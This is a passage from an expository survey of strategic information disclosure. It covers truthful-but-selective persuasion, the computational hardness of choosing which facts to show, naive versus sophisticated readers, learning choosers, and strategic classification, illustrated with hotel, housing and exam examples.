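The result changes if we swap the numbers of the two poor kinds, so that 20 poor hotels have both amenities and 50 have only a bar. "Pool" is now persuasive even if the site shows it wherever it is true, because 30 of the 50 hotels with a pool are good. All three games have the same outcome, with 50 bookings and 80 right decisions, so commitment helps neither side. The truth constraint now reduces the site's bookings. A badge would have brought it 60, but the site cannot get the extra ten because it cannot print "pool" on the pages of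 hotels that have only a bar.

| | 50 poor hotels have a pool: bookings | Right decisions | 20 poor hotels have a pool: bookings | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side commits | 0 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| The system commits | 60 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| The chooser commits | 0 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Naive chooser | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| System that wants to help | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| The system commits and may leave pages blank | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

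The last row of the table shows how easily the protection disappears when a site may leave a page blank. The site announces that it will leave the page blank for all 30 good hotels and 30 of the poor ones, and print "bar" for the rest. A hotel with a blank page is now 50 per cent likely to be good, so the blank works exactly like the badge, and the traveller's right decisions fall from 80 to 70 in the second version. A site can do this whenever it has at least one true fact to show for each poor hotel instead of the blank.

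The same happens in the unravelling argument, where the site can prove anything that is true. Hoefer and colleagues show that a chooser who commits to accept only when given full proof is right every time. But if the system commits first, it does best to withhold the proof. With 30 good hotels in 100, the site again gets 60 bookings, as many as if it had no evidence. Being able to prove everything therefore helps the traveller only if the site cannot commit to withholding proof.

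### How many facts should the system have to show?

A traveller might hope that a longer page would restore her protection. Antic and Chakraborty ask when a system that commits to a disclosure policy can still get the decision it wants every time, even though it must reveal at least k true facts about each item. The system may also add other messages.

Suppose that all kinds of hotel are equally common and that the traveller books if the probability that the hotel is good is at least one half. The site can sell a poor kind of hotel by pairing it with a good kind that has k facts in common with it. For a hotel of either kind, the site prints the shared facts and adds that the hotel is one of these two kinds. The traveller then thinks the hotel is equally likely to be good or poor, and books. The site needs a different good partner for each poor kind it wants to sell. By Hall's marriage theorem,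 a result in graph theory, it can find these partners if and only if every group of those poor kinds has at least as many possible good partners in total as there are kinds in the group.

A larger k leaves fewer possible pairs. If k is zero, any good kind can be the partner of any poor one, and the site only needs enough good kinds. If k covers all the facts, no two kinds match, and the site can no longer mislead her. In between, the site needs good hotels that resemble its poor ones. In the three-hotel example, a hotel with only a bar has nothing in common with one that has only a pool, so a site that must show a fact cannot sell it.

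Antic and Chakraborty extend the condition to kinds that are not equally common and to choosers with other payoffs. For each group of poor kinds, the average value to the chooser of the group and all its possible partners must then be at least zero.

### What commitment is worth

In both versions of the three-hotel example, the traveller did as well without commitment as with it. Glazer and Rubinstein proved in *A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion* (2006) that this holds in general, because the game without commitment always has an equilibrium in which the chooser uses the best rule she could have committed to. Hoefer and colleagues, who build on this theorem, report that Glazer and Rubinstein called the property *credibility*.

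To see why it holds, suppose the traveller's best rule is to book whenever the site shows her a fact from a certain list. The site then shows a listed fact for every hotel that has one. If a hotel has several, showing any of them serves the site equally well. Her rule is credible if the site can choose which listed fact to show for each hotel so that, for each fact, at least half of the hotels shown with it are good.

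If it can't, then some group of poor hotels must outnumber all the good hotels that share a listed fact with any of them. If the traveller struck that group's facts off her list, she would turn away the whole group and a smaller number of good hotels. She would be right more often, so the original list cannot have been the best. The same reasoning in reverse covers the facts not on her list.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will end up in her best equilibrium. Suppose half of the hotels are good and have both a pool and a bar, while the other half are poor and have only a bar. If she books only when the site shows "pool", she is right every time. But in another equilibrium, the site shows "bar" for every hotel and she books them all. She is then right half the time, which is just enough for her to be willing to book, and the site can't get any more bookings.

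That is also the worst that can happen. In any equilibrium the chooser makes the likelier decision after each message, so she is right at least half the time. Hoefer and colleagues conclude that commitment can at most double her payoff, but they find no such limit for the system. In the first version of the three-hotel example, the system's bookings are 0 in every equilibrium without commitment and 60 with it.

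In these examples, the traveller could get much of the benefit of commitment by being suspicious of the right facts. The site has no such substitute, because a promise to show the bar at 20 hotels is worthless if she expects the site to break it. The site therefore stands to gain far more than she does from making its policy public and binding.

### How hard is it to find the best policy or rule?

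A site using badges had to work out only how many poor hotels to include, but a site using facts must first decide which facts should lead to a booking. Making this decision well is the hard part. Hoefer and colleagues show that once the site has decided, a linear program quickly finds the rest of the policy.

The proof uses pairs of facts that conflict, meaning that they cannot both persuade. Suppose each good kind of hotel has a single fact to show. For each conflicting pair, there is also a poor kind that has both facts and is three times as common as any good kind. The site must show one of the two facts on each of those poor hotels' pages. For both facts to persuade, the good hotels showing them would have to be at least as numerous as the poor ones, but there are at most two good hotels for every three poor. The site therefore needs the largest possible set of facts in which no two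 conflict. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard even to solve approximately.

The table lists the best known polynomial-time guarantees for each side, where n is the number of kinds of item. A factor of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible payoff.

| What the items can show | Chooser's rule | System's policy |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Factor of 2 | Factor of about n |
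| At most two facts each | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of about n |
| Each good item has a fact that is hardest to fake | Exact | Factor of about n |
| All items can also stay silent | Factor of 2 | Exact |
| Any true statement | Exact | Exact |

The system's factor of about n is a very weak guarantee. A simple method tries each fact as the only persuasive one and keeps the best result, which is always at least 1/(2n) of the maximum. With a thousand kinds of hotel, this guarantees only one two-thousandth of the maximum. Hoefer and colleagues prove that no fast method can improve the factor to n^(1−ε) in every case, for any fixed ε above zero, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

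The chooser is in a better position. If she accepts everything or rejects everything, whichever is right more often, she is right at least half the time, and this alone gives her the factor of 2. In general, no fast method can guarantee a factor of 2 − ε, again unless P = NP. But she can find her exact best rule in the case Itai Sher called *foresight*, where each good item has a fact that is hardest to fake. A safety certificate would be an example if any poor hotel that could show it could also show every other fact the good hotel has. These results assume that she knows how common each kind of item is; otherwise she also has to learn her rule from data.

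The system's problem becomes easy when it may omit facts, because a blank page that persuades can replace every other persuasive message. If the blank page and "pool" both lead to bookings, the site can leave the "pool" pages blank and lose nothing. It therefore has to check only two cases, one where the blank page is the only message that persuades and one where it is the only message that doesn't. Being allowed to omit facts doesn't help the chooser. If she accepts blank pages, every item will have one, and if she rejects them, she still has her original problem.

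### Finding facts that persuade a naive reader

The site in that model knows that the traveller takes its policy into account. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies a reader who simply accepts the facts she sees and updates her beliefs as if nobody had selected them. Given a list of true facts, a claim E and a threshold p, he asks whether there is a set R of facts from the list for which

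P(E | all the facts in R are true) ≥ p.

He concludes that this problem is NP-complete. This means it is easy to check whether a proposed set of facts would persuade her, but there is probably no fast method that always finds a persuasive set.

The problem is difficult because the effect of each fact depends on the others. Suppose the reader considers all the hotels that fit the facts she has seen. Before she sees any, these are 12 good hotels, 4 poor ones that fit every fact the site could show, and several groups of 20 poor hotels, each group with its own defect. Each fact rules out some of the groups but also one of the good hotels.

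If any group of 20 remains, at most a third of the hotels that still fit are good. If two facts rule out all the groups, 10 of the remaining 14 hotels are good, or 71 per cent. If three facts are needed, 9 of the remaining 13 are good, or 69 per cent. To raise her belief to 70 per cent, the site must therefore find two facts that together rule out every group. With many facts and groups, this is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

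Wojtowicz's own proof starts from a different problem, exact cover, and mistakenly treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no element common to all three, but each pair overlaps. The argument from set cover avoids this mistake, so the theorem still holds.

Wojtowicz suggests that the theorem helps explain why law and other professions built on persuasion have needed so much skilled labour, and why people accept arguments they could not easily have found themselves. But the theorem gives the traveller little protection. With three places on the page, a computer can try all 1,313,400 sets of three facts. With twenty places there are more than 10²⁷ sets, too many to try, but a site can mislead her without finding the best one. Some cases need no search. In Wojtowicz's example, the facts are random measurements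 of some quantity, and anyone who wants it to look large can just report the highest ones.

### Choosing an anecdote

What happens when the reader knows that someone has picked the measurement? In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, the system has n true anecdotes and shows exactly one. We can think of them as guest reviews, each of which rates the hotel at its true quality θ plus some random error. The traveller chooses an action a, such as how much to pay, and wants it to be close to θ. The site wants it to be close to θ + Δ, so its payoff is

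−(a − θ − Δ)².

This site loses if she pays too little or far too much, so its interests depend partly on the truth.

The traveller knows Δ, the number of reviews and how widely they vary, so she can correct for the site's choice. If its policy picks reviews that are on average β too high, her best response is to subtract β. The site then wants a review that is β + Δ above its own estimate of θ. If it could always find one, there would be no end to this, because every increase in exaggeration would lead to a larger correction and then to more exaggeration. But extreme reviews are scarce, and the further out the site aims, the further the nearest review falls short on average. In equilibrium this average shortfall is exactly Δ. If r is the distance above its estimate at which the site aims,

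r − β = Δ.

With many reviews, the shortfall is that large only when the site aims far into the tail, so even a small difference in preferences leads the site to choose a very extreme review.

The site gains nothing from this. The traveller's correction is right on average, so her average action is the same as if the site had been impartial. But her estimate is less precise, because extreme reviews vary more from one hotel to the next. Suppose the site always shows the highest of 100 reviews, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. She knows that the highest is usually about 2.5 points too generous, so if the review is 8.5, she estimates 6. Her typical error is still about 0.43 points. It falls to about 0.02 if the site knows the hotel's true quality and shows the review closest to it.

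A site that could commit would choose the second policy. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for common distributions such as the normal, a system with commitment generally shows the anecdote closest to its best estimate of the truth, however much its preferences differ from the chooser's. This also minimises the chooser's loss. Commitment helps both sides here because the site loses whenever the traveller's estimate is imprecise. In the unravelling example, the site gained from keeping her uncertain, and commitment allowed it to hide what it would otherwise have had to reveal.

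Without commitment, the traveller may be better off with a less informed adviser who shares her preferences. Suppose reviews follow a Laplace distribution, again with a standard deviation of 1, so extreme reviews are more common than under the normal distribution. If a site with a very large collection always shows the highest review, her typical error after correcting for this is about 0.9, and adding more reviews doesn't reduce it. A friend who knows the hotel, shares her preferences and has only two reviews to choose from would show her the more accurate one, leaving a typical error of 0.5.

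## How should a system that wants to help decide what to show?

A friend with two reviews served the traveller better than a site with thousands because the friend shared her goal. But a system that shares the chooser's goal still has to decide which facts to show. Guo and Spiess assume the system and the chooser have the same goal, so any harm to her comes from the lack of space or from how she reads the page.

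### Two ways to read the same page

In Guo and Spiess's model, an item has d features, x₁ to x_d, and a policy σ picks a set I of at most k of them. The page gives the values of those features, so it can show "no pool" as well as "pool". The chooser estimates everything she needs to know about the item, and her loss is usually the sum of her squared errors. Guo and Spiess defend this measure for a designer who doesn't know what the chooser will use the estimates for. If her decision depends on a weighted sum of them, the squared error is the worst loss that any weights of a given overall size could cause.

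She knows how common each combination of features is. After reading the page, the two types of chooser hold different beliefs:

naive: P(x | x_I)

sophisticated: P(x | x_I, σ(x) = I)

The naive chooser estimates each missing value as the average over all items that share the facts she sees, while the sophisticated chooser averages only over the items for which the policy would have produced the same page.

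Under any given policy, the sophisticated chooser does at least as well on average as the naive one, because she could always use the naive estimates. This assumes she is right about the policy and about how common each kind of item is.

### A good policy for the wrong reader

Suppose a traveller values breakfast at 1 and a sea view at 9. Hotels with both, only breakfast, only the view, and neither are equally common, and the page has room to report on only one of the two features. The site adds up the values of the features the hotel has, then reports on breakfast if the sum is odd and on the view if it is even.

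A sophisticated traveller can always work out the feature she doesn't see, so her error is zero. If she reads "breakfast included", she knows that the sum is odd and there is no view. If she reads "no breakfast", she knows that there is a view. A naive traveller still values the view at its average of 4.5 when the page reports breakfast, which gives a squared error of 20.25. When the page reports the view, she values breakfast at 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Each case happens half the time, so her average error is 10.25. It would be 0.25 if the site reported the view for every hotel.

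This is the first of two examples from Guo and Spiess, who give the second feature a general value B where this version uses 9. For any odd B, the naive reader's error under the clever policy is (B² + 1)/8, so it grows without limit as B increases, while the simple policy keeps it at 0.25. They call the difference the *price of complexity*.

In the paper's second example, designing for naive readers can hurt sophisticated ones instead. Each feature is now worth 0 or 10. The clever policy reports the first feature if the two values are equal and the second if they differ, so a sophisticated reader again recovers both. A site that designs for naive readers might report the first feature every time. The choice of feature then carries no information, and the sophisticated reader's error rises from 0 to 25, or B²/4 in general. This increase is the *price of simplicity*.

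The second example depends on a tie. The naive reader's error is 25 whichever feature she sees, so the clever policy would have served her equally well and the site faced no trade-off. If the first feature is worth 11 instead of 10, the tie breaks, and always reporting that feature becomes the single best policy for naive readers, with an error of 25. The clever policy raises their error to about 27.6 but still reduces the sophisticated reader's error to zero.

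A site that doesn't know which type of reader it has should therefore usually design for the naive one. A sophisticated reader's error under that policy will be no larger than a naive reader's, whereas a policy designed for sophisticated readers can leave naive readers with a larger error.

A further complication is that the chooser may know things the system doesn't. For example, a doctor has seen the patient, while the hospital's software has only the file. What a sophisticated chooser knows can only reduce her average squared error, so a policy designed for someone with no outside knowledge limits her losses whatever she knows. Guo and Spiess point out that their proof of this does not carry over to naive choosers.

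### When one more true fact does harm

Suppose a third of hotels are on a noisy road, a third are above a noisy bar, and a third have neither problem. The site wants to describe a quiet hotel to a naive traveller.

If the site leaves the page blank, she puts the chance of each kind of noise at 1/3, and her squared error is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. If it adds the true and reassuring fact "no road noise", she rules out the hotels on noisy roads. Half of the remaining hotels are above a bar, so she now puts the chance of bar noise at 1/2, and her error rises to 1/4.

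"No road noise" is still useful on average, lowering her error from 0.39 to 0.25 across all the hotels where it is true. It does harm only at the quiet hotels, and the site can leave it out for those only because it already knows they have no bar.

If a page has room for one fact, the best policy is to mention noise when there is any and leave the page blank when the hotel is quiet. The naive traveller's average error is then 2/27, or 0.074, compared with 0.083 if every page had to show the hotel's most unusual fact. A sophisticated traveller makes no errors, because she knows that a blank page means the hotel is quiet.

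### Why the sophisticated reader is harder to design for

A site with naive readers can design each page separately. It tries every set of up to k facts, works out what the reader would conclude from each set, and shows the best one. For any fixed k, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of features. Wojtowicz's hardness result for naive readers doesn't apply here because it covers the case with no fixed limit on the number of facts.

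With sophisticated readers, the site cannot choose each hotel's page separately, because changing one hotel's page also changes what readers infer when another hotel shows the same page. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if every feature is a yes-or-no fact and the page has room for only one.

Their proof links the problem to clustering. Suppose four hotels cost 80, 90, 200 and 210 dollars, none has a pool or a bar, and a sophisticated traveller wants to estimate their prices. The site can print "no pool" or "no bar" on each hotel's page. Both are true of all four hotels, so a naive traveller learns nothing about the price from either. But if the site prints "no pool" for the two cheap hotels and "no bar" for the two expensive ones, the sophisticated traveller expects 85 dollars when she sees "no pool" and 205 when she sees "no bar", which is always within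 5 dollars of the true price.

Choosing the words for each page therefore amounts to sorting the hotels into two groups so that the hotels within each group are as alike as possible. This is easy when each hotel is represented by a single number. When each hotel is a point with many coordinates, it is the standard 2-means clustering problem, which is NP-hard.

The rest of the proof restricts the points to two pages. With d yes-or-no features and room to show one, there are 2d + 1 possible pages, two for each feature plus the blank one. The proof adds a dummy item for each of the other 2d − 1 pages. Each dummy has a different correct action, and the penalty for a wrong one is larger than any value the clustering objective could take. Each dummy therefore needs its own page, which leaves two for the points. A fast way to find the best policy would also be a fast way to find the best clusters.

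The proof relies on payoffs constructed for it, so it leaves open whether the problem is easier for a chooser who only wants to estimate the features. Even then, the best policies can be strange. Suppose there are two independent, normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1, and only one can be shown. Showing the one further from its average leaves an error of about 0.36. Guo and Spiess used a numerical search to find a policy that reaches about 0.28, but it divides the possible items into intricate regions that the reader would have to know.

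### Showing what is unusual

For naive readers there is a much simpler answer when the features are independent yes-or-no facts. Let xᵢ be 1 if the item has feature i and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the share of items that have it. The reader fills each gap with pᵢ, so her error is

Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)², summed over the features left out.

The best page shows the k features with the largest gaps between xᵢ and pᵢ. Guo and Spiess describe these as the item's surprises.

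About 2 in 100 hotels have builders next door, so leaving them out of the description of such a hotel adds 0.98², or about 0.96, to the reader's error. Leaving out a pool, which half of all hotels have, adds only 0.25. A site that follows the surprise rule therefore mentions builders first for hotels that have them and doesn't use a place on them for hotels that don't.

A site that must show the same features for every hotel should do the opposite and show those with the largest variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 for the pool and 0.02 for the builders. Both rules treat all features as equally important, so an unusual carpet would count as much as unusual noise. A site can correct this by weighting the errors by each feature's importance.

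To see how much the surprise rule gains, suppose each hotel's page has room for 100 of 1,000 possible facts, which are independent and each true of 20 per cent of hotels.

With a fixed list, 900 facts stay hidden. Each hidden fact adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the expected error, for a total of 144, or an average of 0.144 across all 1,000 facts.

With the surprise rule, the site goes through the facts in a fixed order and prints the true ones. About one in five is true, so the page is full after roughly 500 facts. About 400 of these are false and don't appear. The naive reader still gives each of them a 0.2 probability of being true, which adds 0.04 each to her squared error, or 16 in all. She has learned nothing about the other 500 facts, which add 0.16 each, or 80. Her total error is 96, or 0.096 per fact.

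A sophisticated reader who knows the order realises that the 400 skipped facts are false, much as Antic and Chakraborty's reader did when she was shown the fourth fact. Her only errors are on the last 500 facts, so her total error is 80, or 0.080 per fact.

In general, if α is the share of facts that fit on the page and α is less than p, which is at most one half, the losses per fact approach these values as the number of facts grows:

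fixed list: (1 − α) p (1 − p)

surprises, read naively: αp(1 − p) + (p − α)(1 − p)

surprises, read with sophistication: (p − α)(1 − p)

If the system could show almost 200 of the 1,000 facts, the sophisticated reader's loss would be close to zero and the naive reader's would be 0.032. The fixed list would still leave a loss of 0.128.

Real features are rarely independent, but weak dependence between them adds little to the surprise rule's loss. Guo and Spiess show that if seeing up to k facts never changes the expected value of another yes-or-no fact by more than ε, the rule's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 2(d − k)(2ε + ε²). With 200 facts, room to show three, and an ε of 0.001, the excess is at most 0.8. By comparison, showing no facts would give a loss of 32 if each fact were true of one hotel in five.

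"Strategic Information Design with Truthful Summaries" proposes a *greedy rule* for stronger links. The system starts with a blank page and works out how close adding each fact would bring the reader's estimates to the truth. It adds the fact that helps most, updates the reader's beliefs and repeats. With *early stopping*, it stops as soon as no further fact would help.

The greedy rule can stop too soon. If a site has room for two facts, showing both "no road noise" and "no bar noise" would tell a naive traveller everything about the quiet hotel. But either fact alone increases her error, so a site that follows the greedy rule shows neither. Removing the option to stop doesn't always solve this, because the best first fact may not belong to the best pair.

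### A trial on 1,521 homes

Guo and Spiess compared these rules on data from the American Housing Survey for 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Each home has 44 features, including the owner's estimate of its market value. The buyer is simulated and naive. She starts with the averages and correlations in the data, treats all features as jointly normal and updates on whatever the system shows her. The system may show anything except the price. Half of the loss comes from her error about the price (on a logarithmic scale) and half from her errors about the other features. Showing her nothing gives a loss of 1.

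| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Most surprising facts | Greedy rule | Greedy rule with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7616 | 0.9291 | 0.3917 | 0.3917 |
| 3 | 0.5754 | 0.6317 | 0.2494 | 0.2494 |
| 10 | 0.3851 | 0.4596 | 0.1603 | 0.1603 |
| Up to 43 | 0.2363 | 0.2363 | 0.2363 | 0.1322 |

One fact picked for the particular home does almost as well as ten from a fixed list. The fixed list is built by adding, at each step, the feature that helps most given those already on it. Ranking the features individually instead fills the list with near-duplicates such as floor area, bathrooms and total rooms, and raises the loss with three facts from 0.5754 to 0.6908. Choosing facts greedily for each home also comes fairly close to the best possible choice, which has a loss of 0.2278 with three facts.

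The strangest result is in the last row. A buyer who sees all 43 facts has a loss of 0.2363, but one who sees a selection (a median of 25 facts) has a loss of 0.1322.

### Why less beat everything

Guo and Spiess attribute this to noisy updating, in which features that have little to do with the price can push the buyer's estimate of it in the wrong direction. This does happen for individual homes, but it cannot be the whole explanation. They take the buyer's beliefs from the same 1,521 homes on which they test her, so her price estimate is in effect a linear regression. Adding a variable to a regression doesn't raise the average squared error on the data used to fit it. If noise were the only problem, a shorter list that was the same for every home should not have beaten the full list on price.

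Another advantage is that the system knows the home's true price when it applies the rule. At each step it checks which fact would bring the buyer's estimate closest to that price, and it stops when the next fact would move her estimate further away.

A buyer who sees all 43 facts can be wrong only about the price. Since the price counts for half of the loss, her squared error is about 47 per cent of the variation in prices, the lowest these features allow in this model. With early stopping, her squared error about the price is at most 26 per cent of the variation, even if we attribute the entire loss to it. The extra accuracy comes from the system's knowledge of the price, which it conveys through its choice of facts.

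Suppose a house is worth $400,000. A buyer who sees only its floor area would estimate $380,000. Learning about the third bathroom would raise the estimate to $400,000, and then learning about the old boiler would lower it to $370,000. If the system shows only the floor area and the bathrooms, the buyer's estimate is exactly right, but only because the system chose to stop before showing the boiler.

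In many settings the system doesn't know the answer. Hospital software that picks out lines from a file doesn't yet know the diagnosis, so it could only aim for its own best prediction from the file. In the housing model, a buyer who saw all 43 facts would arrive at exactly the system's best prediction from those facts, so a system that didn't know the price could do no better than show everything. Knowing the price probably also explains part of the large gains from showing one or ten well-chosen facts. The surprise rule, the only one compared that adapts to the home without using its price, did worse than the fixed list. But it also ignores correlations and the importance of each feature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of not using the price.

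Someone could also use the greedy rule to mislead, although this is an inference that Guo and Spiess did not test. Suppose the seller's agent wants the buyer to believe that the same house is worth $450,000 and runs the rule with that figure as the target. The system would add only true facts, choosing those that bring the buyer's estimate closest to $450,000 and stopping before any that would correct it. The calculation would be no harder than before.

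A sophisticated buyer, who draws conclusions from what is missing, can do worse than one who takes the facts at face value if her picture of what is normal is slightly wrong. In simulations where the homes followed the assumed normal distribution, taking the selection into account reduced the buyer's loss from about 0.42 to 0.34 when she saw one greedily chosen fact. On the real homes, it raised the loss from 0.3917 to 0.4393, which Guo and Spiess attribute to the gap between the real data and the assumed distribution. Experiments would be needed to show how real people read such pages.

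### Facts that teach

So far the chooser has known what each fact implies. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies a chooser who gives facts the wrong weight but learns from experience. In the main example, a doctor assesses a patient's risk of infection, and software decides which tests she should run.

The true risk is a constant plus a weighted sum of the test results, Σ aᵢxᵢ. The doctor uses her own weights hᵢ instead of the true weights aᵢ, and assumes an average result for any test she doesn't run. The tests are independent and have a common scale. Leaving out test i then adds aᵢ² to her squared error, and running it adds (aᵢ − hᵢ)². The value of the test to her is the difference:

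aᵢ² − (aᵢ − hᵢ)² = 2aᵢhᵢ − hᵢ².

For a positive aᵢ, this is above zero only if hᵢ lies between 0 and 2aᵢ. If she gives a test more than twice its proper weight, she would be better off without it. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if she leaves it out | Error if she runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
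| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Her error is 0.2525 with all three tests, which is worse than 0.14 with none. Running only tests 2 and 3 gives the lowest error, 0.0925, so the software withholds test 1, the most informative one, because she would misread its result.

But a doctor who never runs test 1 can't learn its true weight. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Over two patients, the pair has the lower total error, 0.1825 compared with 0.2525. Over three patients, the pair's total is 0.2725, so running all three tests from the start is better.

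Noti and colleagues prove that the system can do as well as possible by showing one fixed set of features every time, provided that her error on each feature shrinks towards zero with use and that later errors are discounted by a constant factor δ per round. The system never needs to start with easy tests and bring in harder ones later. Intuitively, if a test is worth learning, postponing it only delays the benefit.

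The factor δ can also represent the chance of another patient. In the example, the software should include test 1 for the fast learner if δ is above 0.64, which means an average of about 2.8 or more patients. If each use removes only a tenth of the doctor's remaining misjudgement, the threshold rises to about 0.90, or an average of just over ten patients. In general, a higher δ or faster learning leads the system to choose more informative features.

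The system can also be wrong about the weights. It only chooses the tests and leaves the prediction to the doctor, so an error matters only if it changes which tests she runs. For a doctor who doesn't learn, the true weight of test 1 is 0.3, and the system would wrongly order the test only if it estimated that weight to be above 0.4.

A fixed list is the best choice here because software that picks tests has to choose before anyone has the results, so it cannot tell which of them will be surprising. Guo and Spiess found large gains from choosing facts case by case, but their system knows the facts before it chooses.

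Noti and colleagues ask whether a system that holds back the more informative test is simplifying the problem or manipulating the doctor. They find no formal difference. Many weather apps show humidity, which people think they understand, instead of the dew point, which better indicates how uncomfortable the air feels. Few people would object to that, but a patient might object to an invasive test that the software selected only because the doctor was used to it.

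### Descriptions that spread demand

A system may also want to help a group of people who compete for the same options. *Decongestion by Representation* (Nahum, Noti et al., 2023) considers a rental site on which many people want the same few homes. The site doesn't set the prices, but it decides which k features appear in the listings, and these must be the same for every home. The paper calls the descriptions "truthful but lossy".

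Suppose two travellers are looking at two homes at the same price. The first home has a sea view and a balcony, and the second is quiet. The travellers value these features as follows:

| | Sea view | Balcony | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second traveller | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With full information, both travellers prefer the home with the view, which is worth 6 to the first and 5 to the second, but only one can have it. If the site picks the winner at random and the loser gets nothing, the quiet home stays empty and the total value averages 5.5.

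Now suppose the listings show only the view and the noise level. The travellers count hidden features as zero, as they do in Nair and colleagues' model but not in Guo and Spiess's. The first traveller still chooses the view. The second now compares 3 with 4 and takes the quiet home. She would have preferred the other home had she known about its balcony, but she is better off with a certain 4 than with an even chance of 5. The total value is 6 + 4 = 10.

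A higher price for the first home would have had the same effect, but sellers set the prices on many sites. The platform also doesn't know what each home is worth to each traveller. Nahum and colleagues therefore train their system on past choices and prices. It looks for a set of features that gives a high score, which is the total price of the homes people choose minus a penalty for every traveller beyond the first who picks the same home. If no feature can lower a home's value and no home is worth more than 1 to anyone, this score is never higher than the true total value.

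Spreading demand doesn't always help, because people may end up with homes they hardly want. Nahum and colleagues prove that renting out more homes this way raises the total value under certain conditions. One is that the hidden features are nearly the same in all the homes that people get, and another is that these people care little about those features. The proofs assume prices that would balance supply and demand if everyone had full information.

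The method was tested in simulated markets with 20 users and 20 items, using preferences estimated from 100,000 film ratings. No real users took part. With 12 features, the method came close to the best possible choice of what to show. Selecting the features that best predicted prices or users' choices did less well, because it ignored how many people would want the same item.

In the model, these travellers can't be misled into overestimating a home, because they count hidden features as zero and every feature has a value of zero or more. Nahum and colleagues also simulated users who assume hidden features have average values, and the method still worked well. But these users can overestimate a home, for example when the site hides the one feature on which that home is worse than other homes.

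Nahum and colleagues warn that a platform could use the same method for goals that its users don't share, or systematically divert some groups from the items they prefer. In the example, a site that earned a higher commission on the quiet home would also have reason to leave out the balcony, and the second traveller would see the same page.

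## How does strategic classification treat the release of partial information?

A person who applies for a job or a loan can react to the rule that decides her case, whereas a hotel cannot react to the traveller who reads its page. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that finds pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. One question in strategic classification is therefore how much the decision-maker should tell people about its rule.

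### A published rule and people who change to pass it

Most papers call the party that decides the *learner*, because it usually has to work out its rule from past cases. The learner publishes a rule f, which turns an applicant's features into 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Her best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

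Passing instead of failing raises f by 2, so a person changes her features only if she can pass at a cost of less than 2. The learner knows this and wants to accept the people who qualified on their original features. It therefore chooses f so that f(Δ(x)), the decision on the features a person presents, equals the true standard h(x) as often as possible.

Suppose an exam board wants to pass everyone whose true score is at least 50, and 100 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants can raise their scores by cramming, which adds nothing to their ability, and passing is worth the effort of gaining up to 10 points. If the pass mark is 50, the ten applicants between 40 and 50 cram and pass, so the board makes ten mistakes. If the pass mark is 60, exactly those with true scores above 50 pass.

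This accuracy requires more work from qualified applicants. The ten between 50 and 60 now have to gain five points each, on average, to get the result they already deserved. With the lower mark, only unqualified applicants crammed.

The same idea works with many features if the cost of changing them is *separable*. In the simplest case, each set of features y has a difficulty g(y), and changing from x to y costs an applicant max{0, g(y) − g(x)}. An applicant who can obtain one set of features can then obtain any equally difficult set at the same cost, so the learner gains nothing by accepting one and rejecting the other. It can accept everyone whose features are difficult enough to obtain and use past cases to find the best cut-off. Hardt and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best possible accuracy, even if the true standard is too complicated to learn efficiently.

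For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless P = PLS, no polynomial-time method can always find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve. Like P = NP, P = PLS is thought unlikely.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. They also argue against relying on a secret rule, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

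### Telling applicants part of the truth

A learner can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies applicants who don't know the rule but share a prior π over the possible ones. The learner has already fixed its rule h and can announce any set H of possible rules that contains h. For example, a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral, or a technology firm might say that its interviews will cover lists and binary trees.

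An applicant who hears the announcement drops every rule outside H and scales up the probabilities of the others:

π(h′ | H) = π(h′) / π(H) for each rule h′ in H.

She then chooses the features that maximize her chance of passing minus the cost of changing to them. The learner discloses everything if H contains only h, and nothing if H contains every rule she thought possible. The model resembles Bayesian persuasion with the rule as the hidden fact, except that H must always contain the true rule h.

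Suppose the exam board has set its pass mark at 55 and can no longer change it. Applicants think the mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 54 to 62. As before, the true cut-off is 50 and passing is worth the effort of gaining 10 points.

| What the board announces | Who crams | Mistakes per 100 applicants | Total effort of qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark is 55 | Those from 45 to 55, to reach 55 | 5 | 12.5 points |
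| Nothing | Those from 52 to 62, to reach 62 | 2 | 50 points |
| The mark is between 54 and 60 | Those from 50 to 60, to reach 60 | 0 | 50 points |

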